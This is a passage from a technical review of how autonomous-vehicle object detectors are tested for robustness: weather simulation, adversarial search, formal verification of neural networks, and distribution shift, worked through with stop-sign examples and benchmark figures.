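Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, derive a criterion from the distance a car needs to stop:

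stopping distance = *s* · *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 · *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. At 48.3 km/h (30 mph), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75), the car travels 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.4 metres while braking, or about 26 metres in total. The tests use 25.55 metres. By the time the car is that close to the sign, the mean confidence of five detectors that there is a stop sign ahead must have reached 0.75, and it must not fall below that afterwards. The second condition is included because the car might stop braking if the sign seems to vanish.

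The five detectors were two versions of YOLO, two of DETR, and RT-DETR, all trained on COCO and not specifically for driving. Vassilev and colleagues ran them in the driving simulator CARLA. The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added more extreme weather and more obstacles, including graffiti and bushes. In clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the detectors met the criterion well before the stopping distance. Of the weather parameters, fog and a low sun had the largest effects.

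The case studies include the following failures:

| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, ambulance partly hides the sign | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | negligible | about 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | negligible | 11–12 m |
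| Dusk with cloud, heavy rain and fog, tree partly hides the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Sun glare, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Thick fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that combined conditions make performance worse. Their figures support this only weakly for the ambulance. The ambulance alone delays recognition to 13.5 metres, and even the worst weather reduces that distance by only about two more metres, which the car covers in less than 0.2 seconds. Glare makes no visible difference to the figures for the altered sign. Fog lowers the confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to almost zero, although the detectors settle on the sign earlier in fog than in clear weather. To isolate the effect of a combination, testers need to compare it with each condition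 alone, preferably in cases where no single condition already causes a failure.

Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical. With ten levels instead of three for each of the five weather parameters, the first set would grow from 972 scenarios to 400,000. Vassilev and colleagues recommend random sampling or a search guided by the scenarios that have already proved difficult.

The criterion accounts for timing and relates a detector's output to braking, which average precision does not. But its weaknesses matter most in bad weather. Every simulation uses a stopping distance of 25.55 metres, even in rain, although the study's own formula gives 50.72 metres on wet asphalt. A detector could therefore pass in the rain and still recognise the sign too late. The mean over five models can also hide the fact that one of them missed the sign completely, since four confidences of 0.94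 and one of zero average 0.75. The value of 0.75 suits this one scenario, and Vassilev and colleagues do not intend it as a general safety benchmark.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 mph, the mean confidence rose above 0.75 at 28 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, the mean confidence was still close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. All five models agreed in the second drive because none had detected the sign. Agreement is therefore a poor sign of robustness unless testers also check whether the answer is right, and the same caution applies to the low spread sought in the ISO/IEC draft. Two drives are enough to confirm that such failures happen outside the simulator, but not to estimate how often.

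### Fog in metres

Neither a simulator setting such as "67% fog density" nor severity 3 in a corruption benchmark corresponds to a visibility that an ODD could specify. Measuring how much the pixel values change is no substitute. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions which altered the pixels more tended to do slightly less damage, because fog changes the whole image but leaves local structure intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels but has drastic effects.

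For fog, physics offers a better scale. In the Koschmieder model, the contrast of an object at distance *d* falls by the factor e^(−β*d*), and scattered light brightens the image in its place. The coefficient β describes the density of the fog. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, it equals about 3/β. Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the street scenes with synthetic fog based on this model, comes in three densities. Michaelis and colleagues tested their three versions of Faster R-CNN on it, here trained on Cityscapes:

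| Training images | Clear | β = 0.005 per metre (about 600 m) | β = 0.01 (about 300 m) | β = 0.02 (about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

The detector trained on ordinary images performs better than the one trained on repainted images down to a visibility of 300 metres, but worse at 150 metres. A result for "fog" that does not state the density could therefore favour either detector. Even the densest level, 150 metres, is fairly mild for a stop sign seen from 25 metres away. The sign keeps about 60% of its contrast, whereas it would keep only 22% if visibility were 50 metres. Good results on Foggy Cityscapes are therefore not evidence that a detector will work in an ODD that includes fog this dense.

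### Synthetic and real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether synthetic corruptions predict performance in real bad weather. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and compared their scores on corrupted Cityscapes images with those on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The mean score over all synthetic corruptions correlated with the ACDC scores at 0.759, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) cites the same kind of correlation as a reason to prefer synthetic corruptions to collecting images in the wild.

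The results for single conditions are less encouraging:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicts results in real fog better than synthetic fog does. This suggests that the correlations partly reflect general model quality, since a strong model tends to do well on any difficult image. The high correlation for snow therefore does not prove that synthetic snow resembles real snow. The standard fog corruption is also flawed because its cloud pattern does not depend on distance, so it hides near and far objects alike.

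A correlation between synthetic and real scores also can't justify a pass mark, because it doesn't measure the gap between them. If every model scored 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1, but a threshold tested on synthetic images would be off by 20 points. Synthetic corruptions can help a developer choose between models, but supporting a claim about recall in real fog requires testing on foggy photographs, or at least knowing how synthetic scores relate to real ones.

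Michaelis and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in detection. Adding repainted images to the training data raised the score on corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2, a 41% increase. On real night photographs from the driving dataset BDD100k, the same method raised the score only from 21.5 to 22.5, though the difference between the datasets may partly explain the smaller gain.

Better fog models do not necessarily close the gap between synthetic and real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) used a pipeline that estimates the depth of each scene before adding fog. When tested on real fog, a detector trained only in clear weather still did marginally better than both detectors trained on the synthetic fog. The study suggests that flaws in the depth estimates and the simulation may be responsible. Training on another synthetic fog dataset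 also showed no convincing advantage over training in clear weather. These experiments concern training, but they also count against using synthetic fog as a test, because a detector that performs well in synthetic fog may not perform well in real fog.

Test sets of real photographs can be small or have misleading labels. Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, contains 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If each showed one stop sign and a detector found 90 of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. On BDD100k, a detector trained in clear weather scored 27.8 in clear weather and 27.6 in rain, but this may not show robustness to rain, because Michaelis and colleagues note that many of the images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. The same detector scored 23.6 in snow, and a detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0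 by day and 21.5 at night.

### Artificial rain and lidar

Test sites can also spray water onto real sensors, which makes rain repeatable without adding it to images digitally. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rain machine's setting is a poor measure of the rain in the test. At the CARISSMA site, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour, so a detector that passed at the 50 mm setting was tested in only about 31 mm per hour. At PAVIN, a covered fog and rain facility, a setting of 17 mm per hour produced about 19 mm per hour, while a setting of 175 mm per hour produced only about 139 mm per hour.

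The size and distribution of the drops also affect the result, especially for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, the number of laser points returned from a target fell as the artificial rain increased, but partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern. In another experiment, with rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, the returning light grew weaker while the number of points hardly changed. So a lidar that does better at a higher rain setting is not necessarily more robust to heavy rain. These experiments also measured laser returns rather than object detection, and a detector may still find a car from half the usual number of points, or miss a pedestrian who had few to begin with.

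Xia and colleagues propose describing the rain along the path between sensor and target instead. They measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared them with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They assign each path an equivalent natural rainfall rate, an uncertainty band and a score for how realistic its drops are, then correct the result by checking whether a lidar responds as it does in natural rain. The two paths they recommend are both within this small area but correspond to 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm per hour. The difference is far larger than either uncertainty band, so moving a test target by a few metres can change the severity level.

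*FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated camera and lidar data from CARLA at three calibrated fog densities, with rain and snow planned. It advises validating any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

### Detectors that combine sensors

Many cars combine cameras with lidar or radar in the hope that one sensor still works when another fails. Whether this helps depends on how the detector combines them, a finding that *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) attributes to MultiCorrupt, a benchmark with ten kinds of camera and lidar degradation. *SARFusion* (2026) runs separate camera, lidar and combined branches and selects one for each possible object, based on the sensors' estimated reliability in the scene. The paper tests this method in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight without training on those conditions, so that any gain comes from how it combines the sensors.

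A test of such a detector has to degrade all the sensors consistently. FogDrive leaves radar undegraded by design. This probably matters little in fog, but rain can weaken radar signals and add false echoes, as Xia and colleagues point out. If a simulator applied rain only to the camera and lidar, a detector that relied on radar would look more robust than it is.

Published scores for combined detectors are also hard to compare. *Repair Before You Fuse* notes that benchmarks differ in their corruption methods, severity levels, trained models and evaluation software. It therefore uses other groups' published figures only as context, and bases its claims on comparisons with detectors it reran under identical conditions.

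## Worst-case robustness: adversarial search and formal proof

Tests with rain, noise or blur cover a limited number of perturbations and usually average the results, so they can miss the most damaging one, which in images is far worse than a typical one. Suppose a classifier's lead for "stop sign" over the next class is a weighted sum of the 6.2 million brightness values in a camera frame, with weights of equal size. If every value moves up or down one level at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the lead typically shifts in proportion to the square root of 6.2 million, about 2,500. If every value instead moves one level in the direction that reduces the lead, the effects add up, and the shift is proportional to 6.2 million. The worst perturbation is about 2,500 times as damaging as a typical random one of the same size, and random sampling would practically never find it.

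Although real networks are nonlinear, many behave almost linearly over small input changes. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) mention fragile linear decision boundaries in high dimensions as a possible cause of vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which better training might not remove.

A classifier *f* is *adversarially robust* at an input *x*, for a size ε, if no change of size up to ε alters its label:

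for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

The bars denote the size of the change, often measured as the largest change in any single brightness value. With ε = 2/255, every value may move by up to two of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes such a property as a pair consisting of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The same form works for a detector, where the condition might be that at least one box with the correct label stays above a confidence threshold.

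### Searching for a counterexample

An adversarial search looks for an *x′* that violates the definition. A common method, *projected gradient descent*, calculates how the lead responds to each brightness value and moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the lead. It then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range, and repeats. Because the search can get stuck, testers restart it from many random points. For one benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, the designers ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

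A successful adversarial search proves that the model can fail, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and see the wrong label, but a failed search may simply have missed a counterexample. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, the designers hid counterexamples in some of the 60 cases, in places that gradient searches have difficulty reaching. The most successful tool found valid counterexamples in 45 cases and another in 39, but a third found only seven and a fourth found none. The aviation software standard DO-178C likewise recognizes that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes.

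Attackers can place crafted objects or printed patterns in a scene, though they can rarely edit the camera's pixels. Pavlitska and colleagues combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, because a perception model's sensitivity to small input changes can cause an accident or be exploited by an attacker. They rate the feasibility of these physical attacks as medium, since the attacker needs physical access or proximity, and the risk as high, since the result may be a crash.

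An attacker also makes the worst case matter more, because someone who searches for a damaging perturbation on purpose makes its frequency in traffic irrelevant. If such perturbations arose only by chance, engineers could weight them by that frequency, as Burton does in his contract.

### Proving that none exists

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the second part of a series on robustness, sets out how to use formal methods on neural networks. Developers describe the network as a mathematical function, state the requirement as a formula and apply a tool, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A proof covers every input in the stated range, including untested ones. A result may be inconclusive because the tool runs out of time or because it works with a simplified outer estimate of the network's possible outputs.

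A small network is enough to show how this works. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, both 0.5, and ε is 0.1, so each input can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two hidden neurons calculate

h₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*) and h₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

and the lead for "stop sign" is *y* = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75. At the original input *y* is 0.25, and the label stays the same as long as *y* is positive.

*Interval bound propagation* passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum *a* + *b* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lead is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, the method cannot prove robustness. But no input produces −0.15, because h₁ equals 0.8 only if both inputs are 0.4, while h₂ equals 0.2 only if *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. The bound is loose because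 intervals do not record that the two neurons depend on the same inputs.

A *linear relaxation* keeps some of this information by bounding each neuron with straight lines. When *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, h₂ never exceeds 0.5(*a* − *b*) + 0.1. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

*y* ≥ 0.5*a* + 1.5*b* − 0.85

which is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals −0.05. The bound is tighter but still inconclusive.

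*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem into cases. If *a* ≤ *b*, then h₂ is zero and *y* = *a* + *b* − 0.75. If *a* ≥ *b*, then h₂ is *a* − *b* and *y* = 2*b* − 0.75. The lead is at least 0.05 in both cases, so the network is robust at this input.

Every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may require a split, and 30 such neurons could produce about a billion cases. Good tools therefore tighten the bounds as far as possible before splitting. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, adjusts the slopes of the lines to improve the bounds and includes the conditions from each split when it recalculates the bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools all combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and run on graphics processors.

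### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* offers a weaker guarantee that does not depend on the network's structure. It turns the network into a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and outputs the label the network gives most often. If *p* is the probability of that label and exceeds one half, no change shorter than the radius

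R = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which is 0 at *p* = 0.5 and about 2.33 at *p* = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

The length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A single brightness value could therefore change by almost 0.58 if no others did, but if all 12,288 values of a 64 by 64 colour image changed equally, each could change by only about 1.3 of the 255 steps.

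Developers cannot calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so they estimate a lower bound from samples. If the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign", *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 0.69. The guarantee is statistical, with up to a 5% chance that an unlucky sample makes the radius too large. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to run that classifier on the road. At 1,000 copies per frame and 30 frames per second, the network would have to run 30,000 times a second.

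### What verification tools can decide

VNN-COMP had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
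|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges for five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, 32 × 32 images | 68,000–76,000 | Every value by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 100,000 | Two input values | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every value by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
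| Simplified YOLOv2 detector, 52 × 52 images | Much smaller than the original | Bounded pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool decided every case for the largest network but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The traffic-sign result reflects the networks' weakness more than the tool's limits, since α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 of 45 cases. These networks use mostly binary weights. Two of the three classify more than 95% of the unaltered German test signs correctly, but that accuracy did not make them robust.

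These shares do not estimate how many images are robust, because the designers choose the cases. For the transformers, they removed both the images that a simple method could verify and those with known counterexamples. *Certified accuracy* is more informative. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained specifically to be verifiable, tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With ε = 8/255, a network of the same type classified only 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The guarantee against larger changes was therefore accompanied by a drop of 26 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

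Verification tools also make mistakes. On the main benchmarks, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Some errors may go unnoticed, because the competition counts a reported proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, and no counterexample contradicted it. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images likely to have a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong results elsewhere. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to output their proofs so that others can check them.

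### From a proof to a safety claim

Suppose a tool proves that a stop-sign classifier is robust with ε = 2/255 at each of 1,000 test images. To conclude that the car will recognise stop signs throughout its ODD, a developer needs four further premises: the changes allowed by ε include those the camera will meet, the 1,000 images represent the ODD, the label for each image is right, and the code in the car computes the same function as the verified model.

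The first premise fails for most weather. At a visibility of 150 metres, fog leaves 60% of the contrast of a sign 25 metres away. If the fog has brightness 0.9, a dark pixel with brightness 0.1 rises to 0.42. This is a change of 82/255, about forty times the proved range. Extending the range that far would include a vast number of images that no fog could produce. At ε = 0.5, the range around every image includes the same plain grey image, so no classifier can be robust over that range for two images of different classes. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a large enough pixel range may contain the images from a new camera angle, but yields bounds too loose to prove anything. A physical attack can also exceed the range, since a printed pattern may change some pixels completely.

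### Proofs over haze, brightness and camera angle

Researchers who work on verification have a good reply to this objection: the range need not consist of independent pixel changes. In the Koschmieder model of fog, each brightness value *x* of a flat sign facing the camera becomes

*x′* = *t* · *x* + (1 − *t*) · A

where *t* is the share of contrast that remains and A the brightness of the haze. A developer can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer and ask for a proof for every *t* between 0.6 and 1. The tool then has one varying input instead of thousands. Darkening works the same way, with a single factor that multiplies every value. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives the example of rotation, where every version of a car image turned by up to five degrees must keep the label "car".

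Changes of angle are harder because a pixel's value does not change linearly with the angle. In an example from Durand and colleagues, the camera turns sideways by up to ten degrees in front of a traffic sign, and one pixel goes from black through white to grey. Their method divides the range of angles into parts, samples the pixel's value in each and fits a line below the samples. It then calculates a limit on how fast the value can change with the angle, and uses this to work out how far the value could fall below the line between samples. Lowering the line by that amount gives a lower bound that holds for every angle. The method finds an upper bound in the same way and passes both bounds to a verification tool. Durand and colleagues report up to 89% shorter run times and 7% tighter bounds than earlier work.

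They also applied the method to networks from VNN-COMP and to a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible, and found weaknesses to camera movement in both. *LARD 2.0* (2026) cites work by Kouvaros and colleagues that provides robustness guarantees for networks that locate keypoints on the runway, which can be used to calculate a landing aircraft's position.

The reply is convincing for changes that a formula describes well, but the proven ranges can still be very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases, typical camera movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, whereas a car at 48 km/h travels about 45 centimetres between frames. The formulas also have to match reality. Durand and colleagues assume a mostly flat scene, a known lens distortion and an unobstructed view. A proof over the haze formula covers only the images that formula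 produces, so a leaf on the lens would need a separate formula and proof. Synthetic fog has also been an unreliable substitute for real fog so far.

### Images, labels and code

Even with a perfect description of haze, the argument still depends on the premise about the 1,000 test images. ISO/IEC call robustness *local* when it concerns a particular sample, and warn that such a guarantee does not extend to other samples. *Global* properties hold for all possible inputs, and developers can state them for a system such as ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Nobody can define the set of valid road scenes in terms of pixels, so developers still have to sample scenes even when a proof covers all the perturbations of each image. They can draw test images at random from the ODD and report the share proved robust, but this share has a sampling error like any other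 test result. *LARD 2.0* points out that work on vision-based landing rarely describes the ODD behind its data in detail, which makes it hard to judge whether the tested images are representative.

The premise about labels is easier to satisfy. Developers can count only images that the network classifies correctly, as in certified accuracy. This still assumes that the annotators were right and that the true label stays the same throughout the range. For detectors, the requirement can be too weak. The YOLO benchmark requires at least one correct box above the confidence threshold, so a network could pass while also reporting many signs that do not exist.

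*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), on the verification of keypoint detectors, notes that the methods in VNN-COMP analyse a network in isolation. The BSI stop-sign detector has a pre-processing step before the model, so a range stated for the model's input does not apply to the camera's input.

The code that runs in the car may also differ from the verified model. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to hold the software versions constant for VNN-COMP because counterexamples very close to the decision boundary can appear or vanish depending on the details of the arithmetic. Delseny and colleagues do not analyze implementation but acknowledge that floating-point effects raise concerns. Converting the model to a less precise number format can change its outputs further.

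A margin can allow the proof to cover the converted network too. In the two-neuron example, the lead never falls below 0.05, so the proof would still hold for a converted network whose lead differs by less than 0.05 at every input in the range. But developers usually measure conversion errors on a sample of inputs, as Scholz and colleagues did for their position sensor, and the error could be larger on inputs outside the sample. They would also have to prove an upper limit on the error across the whole range, or verify the converted network itself.

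## Distribution shift and its effect on risk

Test scores and robustness proofs are based on a sample of images, so they apply on the road only if the system encounters similar images there in similar proportions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can raise a model's error rate even if the model itself has not changed.

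Let P be the distribution of images *x* and correct outputs *y* during development, and Q their distribution in use. A *loss* L measures how bad an output is, for example 1 for a missed sign and 0 for a detected one. The expected loss of a model *f* under each distribution is

R_P(*f*) = E_P[L(*f*(*x*), *y*)] and R_Q(*f*) = E_Q[L(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

where E is the average over many draws. Training reduces R_P and testing estimates it, but safety on the road depends on R_Q. The National Academies point out that traditional machine learning assumes a single distribution that never changes, and that its algorithms and theory break down when the distribution does change.

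A distribution shift can start in the world or in the sensor. Abrecht and colleagues separate the distribution of weather, roads and road users from the distribution of sensor readings, which depends on the first. More rain changes both distributions, while an ageing camera changes only the distribution of readings.

### Three kinds of change

Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, defines three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same:

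| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of image occurs | The correct output for a given image | A fleet drives more at night |
| Label shift | How often each class occurs | How each class looks | A rural road has fewer pedestrians |
| Concept shift | The correct output for a given image | How often each kind of image occurs | A country gives an existing sign a new meaning |

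Label shift can cause harm even when the model recognises each class as well as before. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of the image crops that show a pedestrian and 1% of those that do not. If 10% of crops show a pedestrian, about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, about 49% are correct and the rest are false alarms, although recall is still 95%.

Concept shift also occurs between datasets. In *BMD-45* (2026), a collection of images from fixed traffic cameras, the box around a two-wheeler includes its rider, whereas in the driving dataset IDD it usually covers only the vehicle. The correct box for a given image therefore depends on which dataset's convention the annotator follows.

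Real shifts, such as nightfall, are often mixtures of these.

### Day, night and severity

Suppose a detector misses 1% of stop signs by day and 8% at night. On a test set with 10% night images, its miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. In a fleet that drives half the time at night and passes signs as often at night as by day, the miss rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%. The model is the same in both cases, and each figure is correct for its mix of day and night.

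One response is to state a range of mixes instead of a single one. The National Academies propose benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios, give each a severity, and require the risk to stay below a tolerance for every distribution in a given range. With a tolerance of a 3% miss rate, the detector above would be acceptable if at most 29% of the driving took place at night. The National Academies warn that a single model built to withstand every distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. They expect better results from combining several models or switching between them.

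Severity matters because a shift can raise the risk without lowering accuracy. Suppose a miss at a fast rural junction is ten times as severe as one in a residential street:

| | Miss rate | Severity of a miss | Share of signs in the test | Share of signs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | 2.0% | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Rural junction | 1.5% | 10 | 10% | 40% |

The overall miss rate falls from 1.95% in the test to 1.80% in use because the detector does slightly better at rural junctions, but the severity-weighted risk per 100 signs rises from 3.3 to 7.2. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that the car had become safer.

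### The Ben-David bound

Learning theory offers a limit on how much worse a model can do under a new distribution. The best-known result, named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, applies to classifiers with two classes:

R_Q(*f*) ≤ R_P(*f*) + D(P, Q) + λ

D measures the difference between P and Q relative to the family of models that *f* belongs to. It is based on the pair of models in the family whose rate of disagreement differs most between data from P and data from Q. λ is the smallest combined error on P and Q that any single model in the family can achieve. Under a strong concept shift, λ is large because no model can produce two different outputs for the same image.

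The bound is correct but rarely gives a usable number. If we treat the miss rates in the day-and-night example as a classifier's error rates, the error is 1.7% on the test data and 4.5% in the fleet. A family of large neural networks almost certainly contains two that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image. These two disagree on 10% of the test data and 50% of the fleet's data, so D is 0.4. The bound on the fleet's error rate is then 1.7% + 40% + λ, or at least 41.7%. If the test set had no night images and the fleet drove only at night, D would be 1 and the bound would exceed 100%.

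A more restricted family of models would reduce D but would probably be less accurate. Calculating λ also requires labelled data collected during use, and a developer who has such data can measure R_Q directly.

### Reweighting the test set

If only the mix of conditions has changed, developers can correct the test result instead. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each test image by

w(*x*) = Q(*x*) / P(*x*)

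so that images which are more common in use than in the test count for more. Suppose the test set contains 900 signs by day, of which the detector misses 9, and 100 at night, of which it misses 8. For a fleet that drives half its time at night, each daytime sign has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each night sign a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted miss rate is (9 × 0.56 + 8 × 5) / 1,000 = 4.5%, as it should be. The estimate is imprecise, however, because it depends mainly on eight misses. Its margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way.

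The method fails when the test set contains no examples of a condition that occurs in use. With 1,000 daytime signs and 10 misses, every sign has a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5%. The half of driving that happens at night adds nothing to this estimate because the test set has no night images to weight. The gap is obvious here because the weights average 0.5 instead of 1. For whole images, nobody knows P or Q, so developers have to use coarse categories such as "night" and assume that the images within each are alike. Night images taken only on lit city streets would satisfy that category but not represent a dark country road.

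Leaving a condition out of the training data also matters more than including it in the wrong proportion. Xu trained the detector YOLOv5s on 40,000 images from BDD100K, varied the number taken at night, and tested each version only on night images. In a second series, Xu added daytime photographs that a generative model had turned into night scenes.

| Night images among the 40,000 | mAP at night | mAP at night with generated images |
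|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

The first 5,000 night images raised the score by 10.1 points and the next 15,000 by only 3.6. The generated images helped most where real ones were missing, but the generative model had learned from 4,386 real night photographs. Labelling about that many photographs and training on them directly would probably have worked better, judging by the 41.9 in the second row. Xu used the same random seed throughout, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

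### Drops between places

Researchers usually measure geographic shift by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) does this for pedestrians with KITTI (recorded in Germany) and BDD100K (United States). *BMD-45* does it for vehicles seen by fixed cameras, using a stricter mAP averaged over IoU thresholds.

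| Detector | Test data | mAP when trained on the same dataset | mAP when trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | KITTI | 88.0 | 64.1 (BDD100K) |
| YOLOv7 | BDD100K | 67.3 | 11.1 (KITTI) |
| RT-DETRv2-X | BMD-45 | 83.8 | 33.6 (UA-DETRAC) |
| RF-DETR | BMD-45 | 79.5 | 23.2 (UA-DETRAC) |

Performance drops much more when a model trained on KITTI is tested on BDD100K than in the reverse case, probably because BDD100K also includes night and bad weather. A dataset's size alone doesn't help. For example, UA-DETRAC's 1.21 million bounding boxes show only about 8,200 different vehicles.

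These drops are not purely geographic, because the camera, weather and annotation rules change along with the place. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tried to isolate the effect of labels. They trained the same type of detector on each of four datasets and tested it on the others, counting only classes that both datasets share. Then they replaced each predicted class with the most similar class name in the test dataset. This raised mAP by only 0.012 to 0.036, so differences in naming explain little of the loss. But the replacement leaves the boxes unchanged, so it cannot correct for different rules about where a box should end.

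Chakraborty and colleagues trained one detector on BDD100K and another on Cityscapes, then tested each on the other dataset. One achieved an mAP of 0.275 and the other 0.025. The better result came from the detector trained on BDD100K according to their table, but from the one trained on Cityscapes according to their text. The table is more plausible because it is consistent with the results for KITTI.

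For traffic signs, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports an mAP of 73.1 in dense city traffic, 59.4 on signs of unfamiliar design and 56.6 on unlit rural roads. In the dark, the detector misses many signs, while unfamiliar designs mostly cause errors in the classifier, which has to choose from a fixed list. These figures are only a rough guide because there is one video per condition, and signs appear in 71% of frames in the city but only 13% on the rural roads.

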